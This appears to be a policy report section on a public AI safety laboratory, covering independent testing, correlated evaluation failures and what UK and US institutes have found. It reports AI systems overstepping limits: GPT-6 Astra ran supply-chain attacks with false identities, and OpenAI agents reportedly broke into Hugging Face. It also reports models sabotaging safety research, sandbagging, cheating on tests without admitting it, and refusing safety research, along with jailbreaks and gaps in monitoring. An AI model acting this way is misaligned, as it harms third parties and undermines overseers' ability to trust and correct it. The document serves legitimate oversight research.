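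**Incident analysis.** Every developer has a reason to investigate its own failures. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum can also tell one another about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have shared information on all three, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum hopes to bring in companies that aren't members. Outsiders cannot judge how well this works because, as Felstead notes, few details of the arrangement are public.

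A developer can share a jailbreak without much embarrassment, since an outsider was to blame and rivals may face the same attack. It has less reason to share a report on its own negligence. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a group of OpenAI's agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test in 2026. Other developers would want to know how that happened, and Hugging Face might not want to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

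A neutral investigator could compare both sides' logs and look for similar cases elsewhere. If five developers each see the same odd failure twice a year, each may dismiss it, but an investigator with all ten cases has a better chance of finding the cause. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting, in which companies typically notify an authority within a fixed time, and from incident response, in which they contain the damage. A laboratory could learn from incidents without taking over either job.

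**Basic alignment research.** The first question is hardest to answer here. Some alignment research makes a model more useful, so companies do it for commercial reasons. They also do some that has no obvious commercial return. In 2023, Hammond gave training a model to misbehave as an example of research that companies had no reason to fund. Anthropic has since trained a model on examples of cheating in programming tests to find out when it would learn to cheat. A research programme based on what companies neglected in 2023 would already be partly out of date.

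Most alignment research also doesn't need anything that only a government has. The exceptions are experiments on several companies' models, like the hypothetical study of cheating that found the same fault at three developers. A laboratory can fund the rest through grants to universities and non-profits, and there are plenty of applicants. The AI Safety Fund chose its December 2025 grants from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

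However, publishing everything may be unwise. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances what AI can do, so the laboratory would be spreading those advances along with the safety benefits.

### Auditors and an industry standards body

Companies can buy outside testing as well as do their own. In September 2026 six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

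Auditors may well be good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures. But they depend on their clients' fees, and if several developers hire the same firm, its blind spots would affect all of them, much as a public laboratory's would.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to open a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would follow the example of FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the White House could not agree on an order to provide it.

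The working group had not decided by September whether the authority would test models itself. According to 李, some members thought the American government centre might lack the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add their own. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

An industry body can write standards, and its members know the technology. But it cannot provide classified knowledge, and its founders would be judging rivals' models as well as their own. Companies' lawyers also worry that direct cooperation could breach competition law. A government that wants a small, useful laboratory could leave standards and routine audits to industry and concentrate on the comparisons and investigations that rivals do badly.

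### Common error

Pooling safety work makes several developers more likely to make the same mistake at once, because they rely on the same test, tool or assumption. This is true even when the pooled work is better than what it replaces.

Suppose five developers' models all have the same flaw, and each developer's own test misses it with probability 0.2. If the tests fail independently, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

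A laboratory then offers a better test, which misses the flaw with probability 0.1, and the developers drop their own tests. On average, 0.5 developers now miss the flaw, down from 1. But they all get the same result, so the probability that all five miss it is 0.1, more than 300 times as high as before. If they keep their own tests and add the laboratory's, all five miss the flaw only if all six tests fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.00032, or 0.000032.

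This makes separate tests look somewhat better than they are. The low probability that all the developers miss a flaw protects the public only if whoever finds it warns the rest. Without a warning, each developer still has a 0.2 chance of missing it. Adding the laboratory's test reduces that chance to 0.02.

The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. Researchers move between the companies, read the same papers and train models on much of the same text, so the companies may all overlook the same thing.

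Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. They hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, a majority vote among the programs would cancel out the teams' mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers worked without communicating, but their programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance.

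*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies as the programmers. When 48 of the resulting programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A common safety standard could cause shared failures in the same way. If it defines deception badly, five developers can each write a test in good faith that measures the wrong thing.

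Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a group of three that voted failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, got a less encouraging result from 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but it did not make the failures independent.

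The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the now-old GPT-4o, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

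Developers' safety tests might fail in more varied ways than these models do, but developers use models to write and grade some of their tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Two developers' graders may therefore mark the same flaw as harmless, even if the graders are different models.

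Even a small overlap in what the tests miss changes the probability that all five miss the flaw. Suppose each developer's test still misses the flaw with probability 0.2, but 0.01 of that comes from a blind spot shared by all five tests, and the remaining misses are independent.

| Tests in use | Chance that all five developers miss the flaw, with independent tests | The same, with a common blind spot |
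|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests | 0.00032 | 0.0103 |
| Laboratory's test alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both, if the laboratory does not have the blind spot | 0.000032 | 0.00103 |
| Both, if the laboratory has it too | – | 0.0100 |

The blind spot makes a joint failure about 32 times as likely, though still much less likely than if every developer relied on the laboratory. The developers' own tests would fail together as often as the laboratory's single test only if about half of their misses came from a shared blind spot. That may be true of some kinds of flaw. For those flaws, replacing the private tests with the laboratory's would not make joint failures more likely, and would reduce the average number of misses.

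The last two rows matter more when designing a laboratory. A laboratory that thinks differently from the developers makes a joint failure ten times less likely, but one that hires their former staff and uses their methods adds almost no protection against flaws that all the developers overlook, however competent it is.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to techniques meant to make models safe. If ten safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that they all fail together is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they always fail in the same conditions. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that several techniques share many of the same weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, but it gives a good reason to fund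 a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if it fails in different conditions from the others.

### Would developers cut their own safety work?

A developer that can get free research from a public laboratory may do less of its own. This concern applies mostly to work the developer would otherwise have paid for. If a hypothetical tool were worth $35 million to one developer, public funding would replace that developer's spending dollar for dollar, but there would be no spending to replace if no developer would have built the tool. The laboratory can therefore address part of the concern by asking what developers would do anyway before it starts work.

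Some of the problem remains, because the laboratory will sometimes have good reason to test what developers test too. Suppose the five developers expect the laboratory's test and put less effort into their own. Under the independent figures above, each developer's chance of missing the flaw could rise from 0.2 to about 0.32 before the chance that everyone missed it returned to its level without the laboratory. If the developers let their tests decline until each missed the flaw half the time, the chance that all five and the laboratory would miss it would be about 0.003, ten times higher than if the laboratory had never existed.

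The decline would also be easy to overlook, because the average number of developers that missed the flaw would have fallen from 1 to 0.25. A government that looked only at averages would think the laboratory had succeeded.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether developers have reduced their own safety work because someone else was doing it. There are reasons to expect them to keep a good part of it. Customers dislike models that invent facts or flatter them, so OpenAI has commercial reasons to work on both problems. A laboratory also creates work for developers when it finds a problem, because only they can retrain the model. Anthropic's tests pointed OpenAI to several areas that needed improvement, and OpenAI said it was already working on most of them.

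Developers are probably most likely to cut safety work that protects the public but does little for their customers, such as research on how a future model might escape control. A government should watch spending on this work in particular. It could ask developers to report each year how many people and how much computing power they assign to it, and offer the laboratory's help only to those that don't cut back. Companies could relabel ordinary product work as safety research, so the laboratory's staff would have to read the research as well as the reported figures.

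### Rules for a shared programme

The laboratory's tests should add to developers' own tests without replacing them. The laboratory can enforce this by asking for a developer's results before revealing its own, since a developer that had stopped testing would have nothing to hand in. Testing twice takes time and produces more false alarms, so it makes most sense for flaws that could do great harm.

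The laboratory could also measure how independent the developers' tests are by training small models with 100 deliberate flaws and asking each developer to look for them. If two developers each missed 20 flaws, and their misses were independent, they should both miss about 4 (20 × 20 ÷ 100). Nogueira and colleagues use this calculation for programs that fail the same tests. If the developers both missed 12, they would have a serious blind spot in common, and the laboratory would know which flaws to work on. Small models with planted flaws may be easier to test than real ones, but even a rough figure would be better than assuming independence.

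The laboratory should publish its methods and software but keep some test questions private, as the Tony Blair Institute proposed for Sentinel, so that developers cannot train models to answer them. However, outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they have never seen. The laboratory could let them check its past work by publishing old questions when it replaces them, and a second team could review the current questions in confidence.

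A laboratory with one budget should fund rival methods that are likely to fail for different reasons, rather than put everything into the best one. Suppose the whole budget would produce a test that misses a flaw with probability 0.1, while splitting it would produce two tests that each miss the flaw with probability 0.15. If the two tests fail independently, both miss the flaw with probability 0.0225, less than a quarter of the single test's figure. If they always miss the same flaws, the probability is 0.15, which is worse than the single test. To make shared failures less likely, one team might examine a model's internal workings while another watches how it behaves. Neither team should use the other's grader, or see the other's results until both have finished.

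## What government institutes have produced so far

Before paying for a larger laboratory, a government can look at what the British and American institutes have done with their existing access. It should ask whether an institute found something the developer had not reported, whether the developer changed anything in response, and whether rival developers could use the result. Most of the evidence comes from Britain's AISI, because the American centre has published much less.

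Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. An institute does something useful when it confirms those findings, but a laboratory that did nothing more would be hard to justify.

### Findings that developers had not reported

The strongest evidence for independent testing comes from AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorized scope, but AISI found an important exception.

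AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated the network and the outside world, so Astra could not reach a real system. In some runs, it attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise, using false identities to win their developers' trust. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions prohibited internet access.

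AISI published a fuller account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on 28 September. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of the simulations and Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.5, never completed one, though AISI ran it on fewer tests. These rates depend heavily on the scenarios and on what counts as an attack, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single figure.

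OpenAI had compared the same two models and got the opposite ranking. The OpenAI figures below are the ones Gooding reports.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour in about 54,000 simulated work tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

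Both sets of results may be right. OpenAI drew its 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, whereas AISI chose hard exercises in which breaking the rules was tempting. A company's tests can also resemble the model's training, and on 9 September OpenAI revised its card to explain how one of its tests related to the training. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would reasonably have expected Astra to respect boundaries better than Sol in every setting.

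OpenAI reported the problem AISI had found by summarizing AISI's alignment tests in the card, but Gooding points out that the launch announcement left the result out.

The study's main weakness is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and may have behaved worse as a result. AISI answers that other models have mistaken real systems for simulations and then acted without authorisation. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests in 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

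AISI also tested a remedy in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling Astra plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Any customer could add this short instruction, but a company could not safely leave an agent unattended if it completed attacks in 8% of runs. Asking the model to get permission first would not solve the problem either. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

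Since 2025 AISI has also been testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Developers increasingly use models for that research, and if a model quietly did the work badly, later models could be less safe and people might not know why. The developer found something about this kind of misbehaviour that AISI had missed.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers four Anthropic models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI ran them as research agents in 297 scenarios set inside a fictional AI company. Some of the research would have threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. Automated graders and human reviewers then checked the transcripts for sabotage and found none that a model had started by itself.

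In a second test, AISI gave each model the record of a task that another model had already begun to sabotage, to see whether it would repair the damage or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview was so different. The test situation is artificial, though one model could inherit another's unfinished work in a real company.

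The absence of unprompted sabotage is only partly reassuring. If each scenario were an independent trial, zero cases in 297 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1% (by the usual rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of trials). All four models could also tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so they might have behaved better because they recognised a test.

AISI later looked for unprompted sabotage in GPT-6 Astra before its release and again saw none, according to Gooding. Then in November, OpenAI found Astra quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

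These results can both be true, because half-hearted work may not count as sabotage and the tasks were probably different. But they suggest a limit to what an outside tester can learn. OpenAI can watch a model do real work for months, while AISI sees it in invented scenarios shortly before launch. A public laboratory that wants to catch this kind of behaviour would need some information about how developers use their models internally.

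AISI's most dramatic result mostly confirmed what a developer had already reported. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, and its designers planted no route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

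OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on its own scale for cyber capability, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. AISI independently checked this on a network it had designed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* reports that the agency responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026). A company's statement about its own product might not have prompted that warning.

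Still, the network had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular, a private security laboratory, had got a more modest result from GPT-6 Astra. By Gooding's account, the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. A government that heard only from AISI would be more worried than one that heard only from Irregular.

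AISI and CAISI, as the American centre was then called, also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their joint assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The timing was useful because a developer cannot take back published weights.

CAISI (2026) reports results from two tests, one of which was a public benchmark of 41 tasks where a model receives a known software flaw and has to develop an attack that uses it. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. The most serious outcome was complete control over what the target program runs. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

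The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, but Kimi K3 also trailed the American models in the average number of steps and on the other benchmark.

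The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on the 41 tasks alone. They had also disabled the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A company selling a model has little reason to advertise that its safeguards allow this, or to publish a comparison in which its rivals do better.

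### What developers changed

The published evidence on this question is much weaker. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI's joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards and led to fixes. Beaumont is AISI's director, so this is the institute's own account. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims more broadly that AISI's findings strengthen real systems and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it names no release that a company changed or postponed because of them.

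AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request. They found one in the first model in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took them more than 7 hours and required a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse.

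This is good evidence that some safeguards improved, but not that AISI caused the improvement. AISI attributes the improvement to new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks by several companies. Its testing may have contributed to the repairs, but the companies also had their own testers and commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. Progress was also uneven. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models.

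The sabotage tests come closer to showing a change, because AISI tested successive models from the same developer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that, in the earlier round, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Such refusals are a problem even without sabotage, because a company can't use a model for research it won't do. By April 2026, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

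Anthropic worked with AISI on these tests and could have corrected the problem because of them. It could equally have learned about the refusals from its own researchers, who would have encountered them every day. AISI also expanded and improved its scenarios between the two rounds, so some of the difference may be due to changes in the test.

There is no similar before-and-after result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model at launch, but it attributes this to its experience of using Astra internally, after a serious incident in one of its own tests.

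A public laboratory could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. Before revealing its results, it could ask the developer for a dated list of known problems. Afterwards, it could record what the developer changed and rerun the test, along with a new version the developer had never seen. If a jailbreak stopped working but a slight variation still succeeded, the developer would have patched the example without fixing the weakness. Even if the details had to stay secret, the laboratory could publish yearly totals of the problems it found, those the developers had missed, and those that were gone when it tested again.

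In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI, the American centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Only a few of the centre's evaluations are public. They include two conducted with AISI in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and two of Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American ones.

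Some secrecy is unavoidable, because CAISI's agreements allowed testing in classified settings and a full report on a model without safeguards could help an attacker or expose a company's unreleased product. NIST gives "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, and the unpublished evaluations may well have done that. But outsiders can't tell from the count of 40 evaluations whether they prevented disasters or had no effect.

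### What rival developers could use

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, is probably the AISI study most useful to several developers at once. AISI defines cheating as any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Other researchers had already documented such behaviour. AISI's contribution was to measure it in five models from two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the same cyber tasks.

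AISI ran 475 tests on each model (Cloud Security Alliance, *Every Frontier Model Cheated*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of them, or 67 runs (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8%, or 37 runs (ThreatCluster, *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*). The true numbers may be higher, because AISI used another language model to search the transcripts, and that model probably missed some cases.

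More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model. This is only suggestive, because the evidence covers five models from two companies. If it holds, a developer whose model cheats a lot might be able to reduce the cheating without making the model less capable.

The study also found that two easy ways for developers to catch cheating are unreliable. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are missing from this part of the comparison because AISI did not have full access to their reasoning.

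AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. CAISI also found cheating in its evaluations and built a tool to search its old transcripts for it, so the experience of two institutes supports the need for such checks.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers far more models but is less useful to a developer. AISI combined two years of results from more than 30 systems, and says it did not intend to compare particular models or companies. The report does not name the two models in its jailbreak comparison. A developer can learn from it that much stronger safeguards are possible, but not which company built them, and a customer cannot use it to choose a safer product. By 2026 AISI was naming models in its studies of cheating, sabotage and hacking, which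 made its findings much easier to compare with system cards.

The report's broad trends are valuable to governments in themselves. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60%. AISI also ran studies with human participants, which take more time and money than automated tests. In one, people without scientific training tried to write a workable plan for a virology procedure. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

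The figures aged quickly because the report covered models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote then that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, but a year later two models had broken into its hardest network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares more recent models from different companies. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A public laboratory that publishes trends has to keep updating them, or policymakers will rely on badly outdated numbers.

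Government institutes have also produced software, which lasts longer. AISI released Inspect in April 2024 and has since added tools for problems its testers ran into. One of these, Transect, helps an evaluator follow what an agent did during a long task, pick out the parts that need close reading, and check an interpretation against the transcript. It would be useful for a task like finding 37 cases of cheating in 475 long transcripts.

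Another tool, optstop, determines how many times to repeat a test. It keeps running the test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. To estimate a model's success rate on a task with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 100 runs if the model passes half the time, but only 19 if it passes 95% of the time. Running every task 100 times would waste most of the computing power spent on the easy ones.

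Beaumont calls Inspect and its companions the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools, and says that governments, companies and academics all use them. Few other government-backed tools exist for comparison, and Beaumont gives no figures. Inspect's adoption by other national institutes is stronger evidence of wide use. Governments also use companies' tools. AISI ran its simulations of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Petri and found a fault in the model, which belongs to one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could run the same kind of test on its own model, Claude.

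AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise in testing AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. Joint exercises can show whether two teams get the same result when they test the same model, which a developer would want to know before acting on a bad result. AISI has announced many meetings and cooperation agreements, but these are little evidence of results until they lead to shared tests like the one on Kimi K3.

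AISI's Alignment Project is the institutes' most direct support for other people's research. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That total is considerably larger than the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and would average £450,000 per project if it all went to the first 60. It is too early to judge the quality of the research, since the first grant holders have had less than a year.

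## Getting access to the developers' models

An institute's findings depend on what the developer lets it see, as AISI's incomplete results on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 showed. A laboratory serving several developers will have this problem with each of them, and may have to negotiate for each kind of access separately.

Testers have black-box access when they can only send prompts and read the replies, and white-box access when they can also examine and change the model's inner workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of outside testing today. The term "grey-box" is used inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the inner workings, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to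 the logs and instructions of a system in use, with no view of the inner workings. An agreement should therefore list the specific items the laboratory will get.

### From prompts to interviews

A laboratory can use prompts alone to find out whether a malicious customer could get dangerous help from the product as sold. The developer reveals little that customers won't see later. But finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a dangerous reply. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous replies, while a million customer prompts would produce about 100.

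Prompting is also a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box testing alone seems insufficient for national security.

A version with reduced safeguards helps the tester tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers models both with and without safeguards. A dishonest tester could use the version without safeguards to plan an attack. Developers also give that version extra training to make it answer everything, which makes it slightly different from the release version, so the laboratory needs both. A model that no longer refuses may still perform below its full ability.

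Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it can show whether a model is cheating or holding back. In AISI's test with half-sabotaged work, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes continued the sabotage, and in 76% of those cases it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it, according to the trade publication Forkast. Monitors that read Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that watched only its actions.

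Developers guard their models' reasoning because a rival could train its own model to imitate it. OpenAI let the evaluator Apollo Research read the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini only at a limited rate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends such limits to protect against large-scale copying.

Models do not write down everything that matters, however. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so.

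Even a tester who can read a model's reasoning may be unable to measure its ability. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a version of Sol without safeguards. It tried to estimate how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

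Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A laboratory can use it to bring out skills that prompting doesn't reveal, and to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. The second use matters most for models that have public weights or that customers can fine-tune. Fine-tuning also creates a risk for the developer, because the laboratory ends up with examples that unlock dangerous behaviour, and someone could steal them.

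Fine-tuning a large model also takes a lot of computing power. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. Their comments changed the final procedure. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but reviewers can only judge the experiments the company ran. A model may also have a skill but score poorly after fine-tuning, because the examples were wrong or the model resisted the training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that leading models can reason about resisting if they know enough about their situation, but rarely do so unprompted.

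Access to a model's internals can begin with the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. A tester can use these to calculate how likely a specific reply is without waiting for the model to produce it. Deeper access includes activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers train small programs called probes to recognise patterns in activations, such as one that tends to accompany deception.

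Charnock and colleagues warn that even the word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that fuller access might let someone reconstruct some of its weights. Patterns in the activations can also have harmless causes. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) flagged a model that was hiding its ability on multiple-choice questions, without needing the trigger. It also flagged a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but the researchers could not easily tell a hidden tendency to cheat from ordinary traces of training.

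A tester with access to a model's weights still does not know how the model was trained. Training data can show which dangerous subjects the model was trained on and whether the test questions were included, though even the complete data would not show what the model learned from it. *AI Integrity* recommends auditing the data as well as the model, to catch tampering that testers cannot find by prompting the model or examining its internals. Sharing the data would expose how the developer selects it, which a competitor could copy. The developer could start by listing the subjects it excluded, then give the proportions of each kind of data, and finally let testers run controlled searches.

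Other records show how the company trains and monitors its models. A model that misbehaves less may be safer, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks a tester can't tell which is true from an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems.

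Interviews with a company's staff can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as which tests the company abandoned and why. Interviewers also learn things about one company that would be useful to the next company they interview. Staff can get their answers wrong or shade them in their employer's favour. Outsiders given inside information can still reach unfavourable conclusions. METR (2026) received non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

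### Testing whether a model hides a skill

A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities. If a model sandbagged on a weapons test, its developer might release it with weaker safeguards than it needed. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested how well outsiders could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

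One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to perform badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. A second team had to find those two. The researchers could check the answer by adding the password and measuring how much each model's performance improved.

In a practice round with simple models, the testers had only prompts and transcripts. They caught one of the two sandbaggers.

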